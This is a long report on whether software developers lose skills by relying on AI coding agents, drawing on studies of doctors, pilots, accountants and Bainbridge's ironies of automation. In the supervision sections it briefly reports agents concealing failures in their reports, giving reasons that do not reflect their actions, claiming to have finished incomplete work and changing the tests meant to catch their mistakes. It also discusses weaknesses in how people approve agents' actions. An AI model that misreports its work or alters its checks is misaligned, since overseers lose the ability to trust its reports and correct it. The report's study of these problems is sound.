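Some developers also say they have more time to think about design. For *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, Appiah (2026) interviewed 12 senior engineers, who said they had moved from implementation to strategy and had more autonomy, but were anxious about losing skills. In *The Middle Loop*, Vella (2026) says her survey contradicts the common assumption that the time saved goes into design. Design averaged about 2.9 in both surveys, so engineers spent roughly as much time on it as before. If they also spend less time writing code, design takes up a larger share of their work, which may be what the senior engineers noticed.

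Developers may soon share more of the design work with AI. Anthropic's staff said they usually did the high-level design themselves, but the share of their sessions with the company's coding agent that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10% between February and August 2025.

### How juniors learn on the job

New developers have traditionally learned by doing small tasks and asking colleagues for help. Yu and Moon (2026) argue in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* that AI is taking over much of this entry-level work. In March 2026 they interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight juniors, whom they defined as students or recent graduates who hadn't started their careers.

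Most of the seniors said they now used AI for routine coding, initial debugging and documentation that they would once have given to a junior. One startup founder began as a part-time developer doing this kind of work and credited it with getting him where he is, but he couldn't think of anything a junior does better than a Claude subscription. He also said nobody had solved the problem of where the next seniors would come from.

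Another senior defined seniority as knowing how work should not be done, and said juniors can no longer learn this from bad examples. One of the juniors said, "I don't know what not to do." Reviewers need this kind of knowledge to recognize bad code.

The juniors could describe only what they had missed at university, so the evidence about workplaces comes from six seniors whom the researchers found through their own networks. One of them, an engineer at a large company, disagreed, saying that juniors' work and what they learned from it had hardly changed, except that they now had AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training may protect juniors at large companies, which is plausible but rests on very few interviews.

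The senior who said juniors can't learn from bad examples works on a team that designed its training to start with small tasks, such as adding a missing period to a live product. The newcomer takes that change through review and release. The tasks then get larger, with no instructions on how to solve them, until the newcomer has to find a problem to work on. AI could add the period in seconds, so the team is choosing to spend time on training.

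Juniors may also be losing contact with senior colleagues. One Anthropic employee said 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer there was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees said they worked with colleagues as much as before. Fewer questions could still be a problem, because seniors sometimes learn from a question that a junior is working on the wrong thing. An engineer in Vella and Blincoe's second survey said unsupervised juniors using AI sometimes pursue unsuitable solutions "much further".

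*From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of ten senior and ten junior engineers, found that juniors struggled to find a balance between relying on coding agents too much and cautiously avoiding them. The seniors kept control by giving detailed instructions and drew on instincts they had formed before AI. Five of the seniors also reviewed the juniors' prompts without knowing who had written them. Regular prompt reviews might give seniors some of the insight into juniors' thinking that they used to get from juniors' questions.

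### Public complaints

The most alarming accounts come from the press and online forums. In 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, published in May 2026, developers spoke anonymously because they had signed confidentiality agreements or feared retaliation. In an extract reprinted on Slashdot, one says they had forgotten how to build an interface with Laravel, a toolkit for making websites, and that this frightened them. Another feels less able to reason through a problem or a design. An experienced developer could probably relearn Laravel fairly quickly, but losing the ability to reason about design would make it much harder to supervise an AI agent.

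A new employee at a large technology company said the pressure to use AI had made it harder to learn the company's code. Vella and Blincoe's respondents, by contrast, said AI helped them understand unfamiliar programs. The effect may depend on whether people ask AI to explain code or to write it.

These interviews illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) has the same limitation. It analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, two sites where programmers discuss their work. The researchers found the posts by searching for "AI slop", an insulting name for low-quality AI output, and excluded a thread about using AI successfully. One commenter described a "Catch-22": using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but people become experienced by working without AI doing everything for them.

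Public accounts can also be biased in AI's favor. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) argues that the most widely read ones come from companies selling the tools and from the engineers with the most to gain. It contrasts these with the account of a junior engineer who felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing a manager's instructions on to the AI.

### Can developers notice their own decline?

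Even a representative group of honest developers might misjudge their own skills. Vella and Blincoe point out that developers in METR's first experiment took 19% longer with AI but estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. If people can't tell whether AI sped them up on recent tasks, they may also miss a gradual loss of skill, especially while AI keeps the quality of their work high. The agent users in the web game experiment correctly sensed that they understood less, but they were judging a small program they had just finished, which is much easier than comparing their current skills with those of a year ago.

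Developers could also overestimate their decline. Long before AI, they forgot the details of libraries they hadn't used for a while, and someone who has just read that AI weakens people's thinking may blame AI for ordinary forgetting.

People are probably better at noticing large changes in their habits. Srinivasa Desikan describes a developer, Namanyay Goel, who realized during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation. He had been pasting error messages into a chatbot instead of working out what they meant. Goel could see that he was getting less practice, but he would have needed a test to find out whether he had become worse at debugging.

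## Measured skill loss among doctors, pilots and accountants

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether experienced developers lose skills by using AI, but researchers have studied experienced doctors, airline pilots and accountants who had to work without their usual tools. Some did worse than they once had, or worse than their training would suggest. But the best-known result, from colonoscopy, has several possible explanations, and a larger study found no lasting loss.

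### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out each center's first 100 examinations with the tool in place, to give doctors time to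 get used to it.

Before they started using AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might be part of the reason.

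The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. In the second period they did 1,382 examinations of the kind studied, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from everyone else, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come.

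The results of the examinations done with AI make it more likely that the mix of patients changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. A randomized trial had found that the same tool raised detection by about 20%, so equally skilled doctors seeing similar patients should have reached about 34%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors becoming less careful could also explain the result, but only if they were less careful when using AI too.

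The drop also varied widely between centers. Detection fell by 12 points, from 39.7%, at the center with the highest starting rate, and by less than one point at the center with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations. The review found no other direct evidence that medical AI had weakened doctors' unaided performance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Centers that never adopted AI would have been a useful comparison group, as neighboring countries were in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban.

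Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practiced for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and doctors could presumably regain motivation and focus faster than a lost skill.

### A larger study in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

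| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors show no remaining gain once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept part of their gain, because some of those with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase. They had also gained about a year and a half of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

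Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any harm may fade once people stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't measurably help them while they had it. The Norwegian study may also have missed a decline in finding small growths. The Polish study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

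Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors learning endoscopy and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. The colonoscopy research gives reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

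### Pilots who could still steer but lost track

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. A copilot carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 ever practiced with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. But when they steered by hand on the way to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in only 10% of cases, compared with 2% on autopilot, and the difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble with speed after an abandoned landing, when a lot happens at once. In one of the two hand-flying conditions,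 they were more than 10 knots off in 12 of 32 cases, compared with two of 32 in the other.

The researchers also made the pilots navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Separately, they secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. These tasks caused more frequent and more serious problems. Pilots had difficulty keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding which step came next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight up to date is "flat-out intellectual work". All but one of the pilots could tune in a beacon correctly, but in five of 32 cases they missed an assigned altitude, by an average of 4,686 feet. That looks more like losing track of the plan than poor steering.

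Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. They inferred a loss because all 16 had trained in radio navigation and none still practiced it without the computer. They also describe an older experiment, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), that tested pilots twice. Those pilots learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls, but their thinking skills, including their memory for procedures, had deteriorated significantly.

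The airline pilots' minds wandered more when the autopilot was on, even though their job still included checking the automation's work, which in principle should have kept their thinking skills in use. When researchers asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about, their minds were on something unrelated 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills only if they closely follow what the automation is doing. The cause could also run the other way, since pilots who understand navigation less well may find it harder to stay interested.

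This split matters for programmers because nearly all their work depends on thinking skills. Typing and using familiar commands are their closest equivalent to hand-flying. Working out a program's state, deciding what to check next and noticing that a plausible result is wrong are much more like navigating and recognizing a failed instrument. A developer who tries coding by hand after a year with agents might find that they can still write a loop right away, and wrongly conclude that they can still diagnose faults as well as before.

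### Accountants who no longer knew what their software did

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. These assets lose value over time, and under Finnish rules the loss recorded in a company's accounts can differ from the one in its tax return. The software tracked this difference, filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to the accountants.

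The accountants struggled to do it. For two years nobody allocated certain differences between the accounts and the tax return, because nobody had realized that the old software had been doing this. For the same reason, they hadn't been able to tell managers which features the new system needed. Eventually the company had to pay the old software's maker for help.

This evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers didn't test anyone's skills. Only three of the employees interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems, and one of them had never done the work by hand, so she had failed to form the skill rather than lost it. The 2018 paper says the automation lasted more than a decade, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) dates it from 2008 to 2015. Seven years is probably right, since the later paper gives a more detailed timeline.

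The 2023 paper describes how the skill loss reinforced itself. The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped paying attention to how it reached its results. They stopped keeping up with tax law, because updates took care of any changes, and they sent the software's reports to the tax office unchecked. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," one accountant said. As their knowledge faded, doing the work by hand would have become harder, which gave them even more reason to rely on the software.

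Managers had no reason to step in, because the work was getting done faster and with fewer errors. They had made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and sharing it with the others, but didn't require the others to keep their skills up. That accountant left soon after the company decided to drop the software. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations while everything worked.

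The accountants did recover, by working backwards from old reports to see how the software had reached its figures, taking courses and writing manuals for one another. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. The researchers based their explanation on this one company, so it is a plausible account of how skills can fade unnoticed but doesn't prove that they usually do.

### Would AI make the loss faster?

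Macnamara and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that AI assistants could erode skills faster than older automation does. An autopilot follows fixed rules and usually hands control back when conditions become abnormal, so the pilot still has to interpret unusual situations. An AI assistant can also help interpret the situation and choose what to do, so the expert gets less practice at judgement. Since thinking skills fade faster than physical ones, the researchers expect more use of AI to lead to more skill loss.

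They also think experts may not notice the loss while still doing the job. The accountants' experience fits this, although their software followed fixed rules. The claim that AI is worse than older automation has much less support, because none of these studies compared the two and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after using AI.

### How far this applies to software

The accountants' work is the most like programming. They were responsible for results that a machine produced, and the machine was right so often that checking seemed pointless. Developers could lose track of what their agents do in the same way, especially on rare jobs such as restoring a damaged database. Developers might not notice this until they change tools or the agent fails.

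The size of any loss is harder to generalize to developers. The colonoscopy AI only marked spots on a screen, and the doctor still did the whole examination. A coding agent can do nearly all the work on a change, so the loss among developers could be larger. But developers can usually stop and look things up, which a pilot with a failed instrument can't do for long. Coding agents also seem to make mistakes more often than the accounting software did, and each mistake is a chance to practice debugging if the developer doesn't just ask the agent to fix it.

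Software companies would also find it harder to notice a decline. Colonoscopy centers can use records they already keep to calculate how often their doctors find adenomas, with or without AI. A software company can count the bugs that reach its customers, but that count measures the developers and their AI together. The company would have to test its developers to find out how many bugs they would catch without AI.

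## The ironies of automation and the supervision of coding agents

Long before AI wrote code, Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people who supervise a machine might lose the skills they need to do so. She argued that automating a plant can make its operators' job harder instead of removing it. She wrote mainly about process industries, in which a computer runs the plant and a person watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Strauch (2017), in a tribute with the same title, places her paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when managers and regulators wanted to remove human error by removing the operators. Bainbridge thought this would backfire, because the more advanced the system is, the more may depend on the remaining person.

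Researchers now apply Bainbridge's argument to coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that her evidence comes from industry and predates modern AI, so applying it to code review is an analogy. The analogy fits some parts of a developer's work much better than others.

### What supervising a coding agent involves

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers started from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, developed for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. In that account, a supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into commands, monitors it, intervenes when necessary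 and learns from the result. Park and colleagues ended up with seven stages instead of these five.

| Stage | What the developer does | Closest stage in Sheridan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals and limits, which the agent can act on directly | Plan, and the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning and changes as it works | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
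| Review | Reads the finished code, runs tests, tries the feature | Part of Monitor |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teach |
| Manual Fix | Takes over and corrects the code | Part of Intervene |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in files that guide the agent next time | Learn |

After Teach or Manual Fix, the developer reviews the work again, and this repeats until she is satisfied.

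The last row could matter for skill because Sheridan's supervisor learns by improving their own understanding, while these developers often put the lesson in a file for the agent. One developer on Reddit had the agent record each of its mistakes in a shared list. That may stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but it is also cognitive offloading, so the developer may remember less.

Manual Fix is the only stage in which the developer takes over the coding, and it may be fairly rare. In 30 Reddit discussions, Park and colleagues found 366 passages about reviewing and 40 about fixing code by hand. People may have more to say about reviewing, so these counts don't show how developers spend their time. The researchers had also explained Sheridan's stages to the 19 developers before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the result. Park and colleagues didn't measure how supervising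 affects developers' skills.

### The tasks left over

In one of Bainbridge's ironies, designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support. Automating the easy parts can also make the remaining parts harder.

Developers have more say than plant operators did over which tasks they keep for themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 agent users, 51% of whom said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they would accept AI. Most would let it produce work under their oversight, but they were more protective of design, collaboration, and tasks they identified with.

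However, the Microsoft developers were also more willing to let AI make decisions on tasks they found demanding. Bainbridge's operators kept the hard parts of the job and lost practice on the easy ones, whereas a developer who hands over demanding work loses practice in the skills she would need if the agent failed. Bainbridge's irony applies best to debugging, since people are often left with the faults the agent couldn't fix.

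### Skills that fade and skills that never form

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

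Mental skills have a similar problem. Bainbridge wrote that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Operators who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises won't understand or remember much of it. Research on retrieval practice supports her point about retrieval, and the Trio experiment is consistent with her point about developing knowledge through use. Evidence from other professions is more mixed on whether experts lose skills they already have.

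She also reported a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. Later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills. Many developers who supervise agents today learned to program before AI, so their success is little evidence of how well people who start with agents will supervise them. The same worry comes up in the interviews with senior engineers in South Korea and at Anthropic, but nobody has yet followed a generation of developers long enough to test it.

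Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Their operators get little practice, unlike those who deal with alarms all day. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) draws on Bainbridge's paper to argue that engineers need to be taught to supervise, since their education has mostly prepared them to produce things. The argument is conceptual, and Alenezi doesn't test the proposed curriculum.

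Current agents still fail often, which gives developers practice somewhat as frequent alarms do for operators. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often saw plausible but incorrect output. As agents improve, developers will get less practice at tracing such failures, and their employers may see less reason to pay for training to make up for it.

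### Catching up with the current state

Some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Bainbridge explained that, besides knowing the current readings, they had to work out what was likely to happen next and what they might do about it. A person who has been out of the loop and must act quickly has very little of this knowledge.

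Of the premises, this one has the best support in software, where the equivalent is knowing how a program works and what has recently changed. Agent users in the web game experiment understood less of their own code than students who had written most of theirs. In the survey of agent users, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. One developer in the Reddit discussions periodically rewrote a risky function by hand "just to keep the map in my head".

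Losing track of a program, though, is comprehension debt rather than a loss of skill. A plant operator who had kept every skill would still have come in early to find out what the process was doing.

### Watching for rare faults

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one.

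Approving an agent's actions seems to have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, participants blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

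Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the automatic check still lets 11% through. The fall during a session looks more like fatigue than lost skill, and a break might reverse it.

Users approve the agent's plans less readily, rejecting 39% of them. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. This is plausible, but plans are also more likely than routine commands to need changes.

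Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not check its actions as carefully, and could let it delete a database, for example. Among surveyed developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

### How code differs from a control room

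Bainbridge thought some automated systems would be harder to supervise than others. She wrote that the right solution depends on how fast things can go wrong and how much it costs to shut the system down, among other factors. She also concluded that people who aren't under time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers".

By those standards, software has advantages. A reviewer can usually leave a change until the next day, and programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change. They can also run a failing program repeatedly to find out why it fails, which would be unsafe with a reactor.

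These advantages shrink once the software is in use. If a payment system fails, every minute costs money, and the developer on call is in much the same position as a plant operator. Restoring the old code won't bring back deleted data or make a leaked password secret again. Such deletions and leaks may leave no trace in the code, and only 20% of the surveyed developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

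Code also stays open to inspection, but there may be too much of it to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. Reading 15,000 lines in a 40-hour week would mean about six lines a minute, with no time for anything else. In the survey of agent users, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. Many developers therefore check the result in other ways. For example, 63% compared it with the requirements.

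Bainbridge wanted operators to be able to trace a computer's decisions back to the point where they disagreed. Agents can explain their work, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Developers can, however, test many explanations of code by running it. The paper also raises the concern, which remains a hypothesis, that companies could create a feedback loop by training agents on the approvals of tired people. The agents might then get better at winning approval than at doing the work.

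### Agents that check other agents

Unlike a plant operator, a developer can easily ask another AI for a second opinion. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) goes further and proposes that agents review most changes without a person. He argues that people can't check agents' code properly and end up approving it because it looks right and passes the tests. People would still decide on high-risk changes and new designs. Monperrus bases his argument on other people's research. His proposal would bring back Bainbridge's problem, because people would face the hardest decisions with little routine practice.

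A reviewing agent helps only if it notices faults that the first agent missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, 30% do and the second reviewer adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are closer to the second case, because they share training data and probably blind spots.

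In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, ten of which were code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by a different company's model raised this to 56.7%. This fits the idea of shared blind spots, but the second model may also just have been a better reviewer, since using both models did not clearly beat using the second model twice. Even the reviews by both models together missed more than 40% of the errors, though newer models would probably miss fewer.

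When an AI reviewer wrongly accepts a change, a developer can sometimes catch the mistake by reading the full review and not just the verdict. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes at one setting, but 16 of those reviews named the defect. A developer reading those 16 would still have had to recognize that the defect mattered, which takes some of the same skill as finding it.

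### When weaker checking leads to more failures

Even if developers get worse at checking code, their software may not fail more often, because the AI may be making fewer mistakes. The number of faults that reach users is:

escaped faults = changes × share faulty × (1 − share caught)

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Changes | Faulty | Faults caught | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
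| Older AI, strong checking | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Better AI, weak checking | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| Better AI, weak checking, more changes | 5,000 | 2% | 30% | 70 |

In the second row, developers catch far fewer of the faults, yet users see fewer failures. A manager who counted only failures would think that supervision had improved. In the third row, the same AI and developers let through 70 faults because the company makes five times as many changes. The fault rate is a fifth of the original, but developers miss 3.5 times the original share of faults, so failures exceed the original 20 once the company makes more than about 1,430 changes.

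Even when failures fall, weaker checking lets through faults that developers would otherwise have caught. If they still caught 80% of the faults, only four would get through in the second row and 20 in the third. The formula also counts every fault equally, although one that charges customers twice matters more than a misplaced button.

Real fault rates depend heavily on when someone counts the errors. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by AI and found errors in 15 of the 105 times the AI generated code (14.3%). Only four were in the program itself, and most of the others were in its tests. All 15 were fixed before the code was saved to the project's record, so a later reviewer would not have seen them. The count also excludes any errors that nobody noticed.

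A falling catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer has lost skill. Suppose she catches 90% of obvious faults and 20% of subtle ones. If 86 of 100 faults are obvious, she catches about 80 in total. If better AI leaves only 20 faults, 17 of them subtle, she catches about six, or 30%. Her catch rate has fallen because a larger share of the faults are subtle, even though her skill hasn't changed.

### Do supervisors lose the ability to supervise?

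Mitchell and colleagues think that supervising AI erodes the supervisor's skills, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". But some of their evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who checked its work. The difference matters because checking can itself be practice. A developer supervising an agent keeps using the skills she needs if she reads changes closely and traces failures to their causes, but not if she skims the summary and sends every error back to the agent.

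The paper rejects the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Developers do change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints an analysis by Anthropic, reports that more experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

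This could mean that they have learned when to step in. But people who no longer approve each action can only stop one by interrupting, and they may also be giving the agent harder tasks. The figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, or whether they could find the fault themselves after stopping the agent.

No study has shown the same developers becoming worse at finding comparable faults after months of supervising agents, so the case for skill loss among supervisors still rests mostly on inference. Skills generally fade without practice, and developers who delegate nearly all their coding and debugging get much less of it. Some of them are probably getting worse at diagnosing faults, but how much worse and how quickly is unknown. Researchers have found that people pay poor attention to agents' requests and understand code less well when they didn't write it. Both problems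 can let faults through, but they may not reflect lost skill, since rest or time with the code may fix them.

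## Whether programming knowledge still matters when agents write the code

Losing a skill is a problem only if people still need it. The first programmers wrote a machine's instructions directly, or in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. From the 1950s, compilers took over this work by translating more readable languages, such as FORTRAN, into machine instructions. Most programmers today can't write assembly and never need to, because a few specialists handle the cases that still require it. Agents may now be making coding a specialty too.

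### The compiler argument

People who make this argument can accept the evidence of skill loss and still deny that it matters. Programmers who learned the Trio library with AI did worse on a quiz they took without it, but most professional programmers would fail a quiz on the machine instructions behind their own programs, and few people worry about that. Programmers who had kept writing assembly for practice in 1960 would have stayed better at reading it, but would have had less time for the larger programs that compilers made possible.

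*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes how programmers kept checking after they could no longer inspect every instruction a compiler produced. They used proofs of correctness, standard test suites and, much later, automated comparisons between compilers. By this reasoning, developers who struggle to read everything an agent writes should work on better tests instead. Customers have also commissioned software for decades without reading any of the code.

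### What made compilers safe to trust

Programmers could stop reading machine instructions because a compiler has a precisely defined job, does it the same way each time and rarely gets it wrong. An agent's job is less precisely defined, its output varies more and it makes mistakes more often, though some of these differences matter more than others.

The rules of a programming language define what nearly every statement means, so people can check whether a compiler has translated it correctly. A request to an agent such as "let customers cancel their orders" has no such rules behind it, and it leaves open whether customers can cancel after the parcel has shipped and whether someone who paid with a voucher gets money back. The agent has to pick an answer or ask, and a user who never thought of the question may not notice which answer it picked. People who hire human developers have the same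 problem, but they can usually ask someone who understands the code.

The analogy between agents and compilers is probably weakest when it comes to maintaining the output. A compiler normally produces the same instructions from the same program and settings, so programmers keep their source code, regenerate the instructions whenever they like, and hardly ever have to maintain them. An agent may write two different programs in response to the same request. That is harmless in itself, since two good developers would also write different programs, but it means that a team can't keep the request and throw away the code. People will have to repair and extend that code later.

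Researchers were still finding faults in C compilers in 2011, but such faults are so rare that a programmer whose program misbehaves can nearly always assume the mistake is in her own code, which she can read. If an agent wrote the code, the mistake may be the agent's rather than a fault in her request. *A Case Study* points out that an agent may also change the tests meant to catch its mistakes.

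### What agents can do in late 2026

How well agents do depends heavily on how much the person has spelled out. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of test tasks for agents. The prompt asks for part of a network-analysis library to be rewritten to run at least 5,000 times faster, and it states what a hidden checker will compare. With a specification this complete, the agent's job starts to resemble a compiler's. The best models now do so well on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call the test set saturated.

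Agents do worse when the request is informal, as most requests at work are. For FrontierCode 2.0, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and specified what a change needs for them to accept it. The prompts omit some of these requirements. For example, a prompt may mention a bug in one place when the same bug also occurs elsewhere, and a thorough agent should fix both. A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted score.

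Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's newest model scored 49.1% on the benchmark, up from 32.4% for the previous version. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. These are average scores, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. The benchmark also sets a stricter standard than people usually meet. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and reviewers often found cases that the original change had overlooked. A score near 50% could therefore reflect better work than it appears to, and it would help to know how a good developer scores on the same tasks.

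OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, so Anthropic's comparison doesn't include it. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the cheaper Sol nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering, though they rank it first on their own very hard test of 11 fields, with 19.3% against 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The best coding score has probably changed little since early November.

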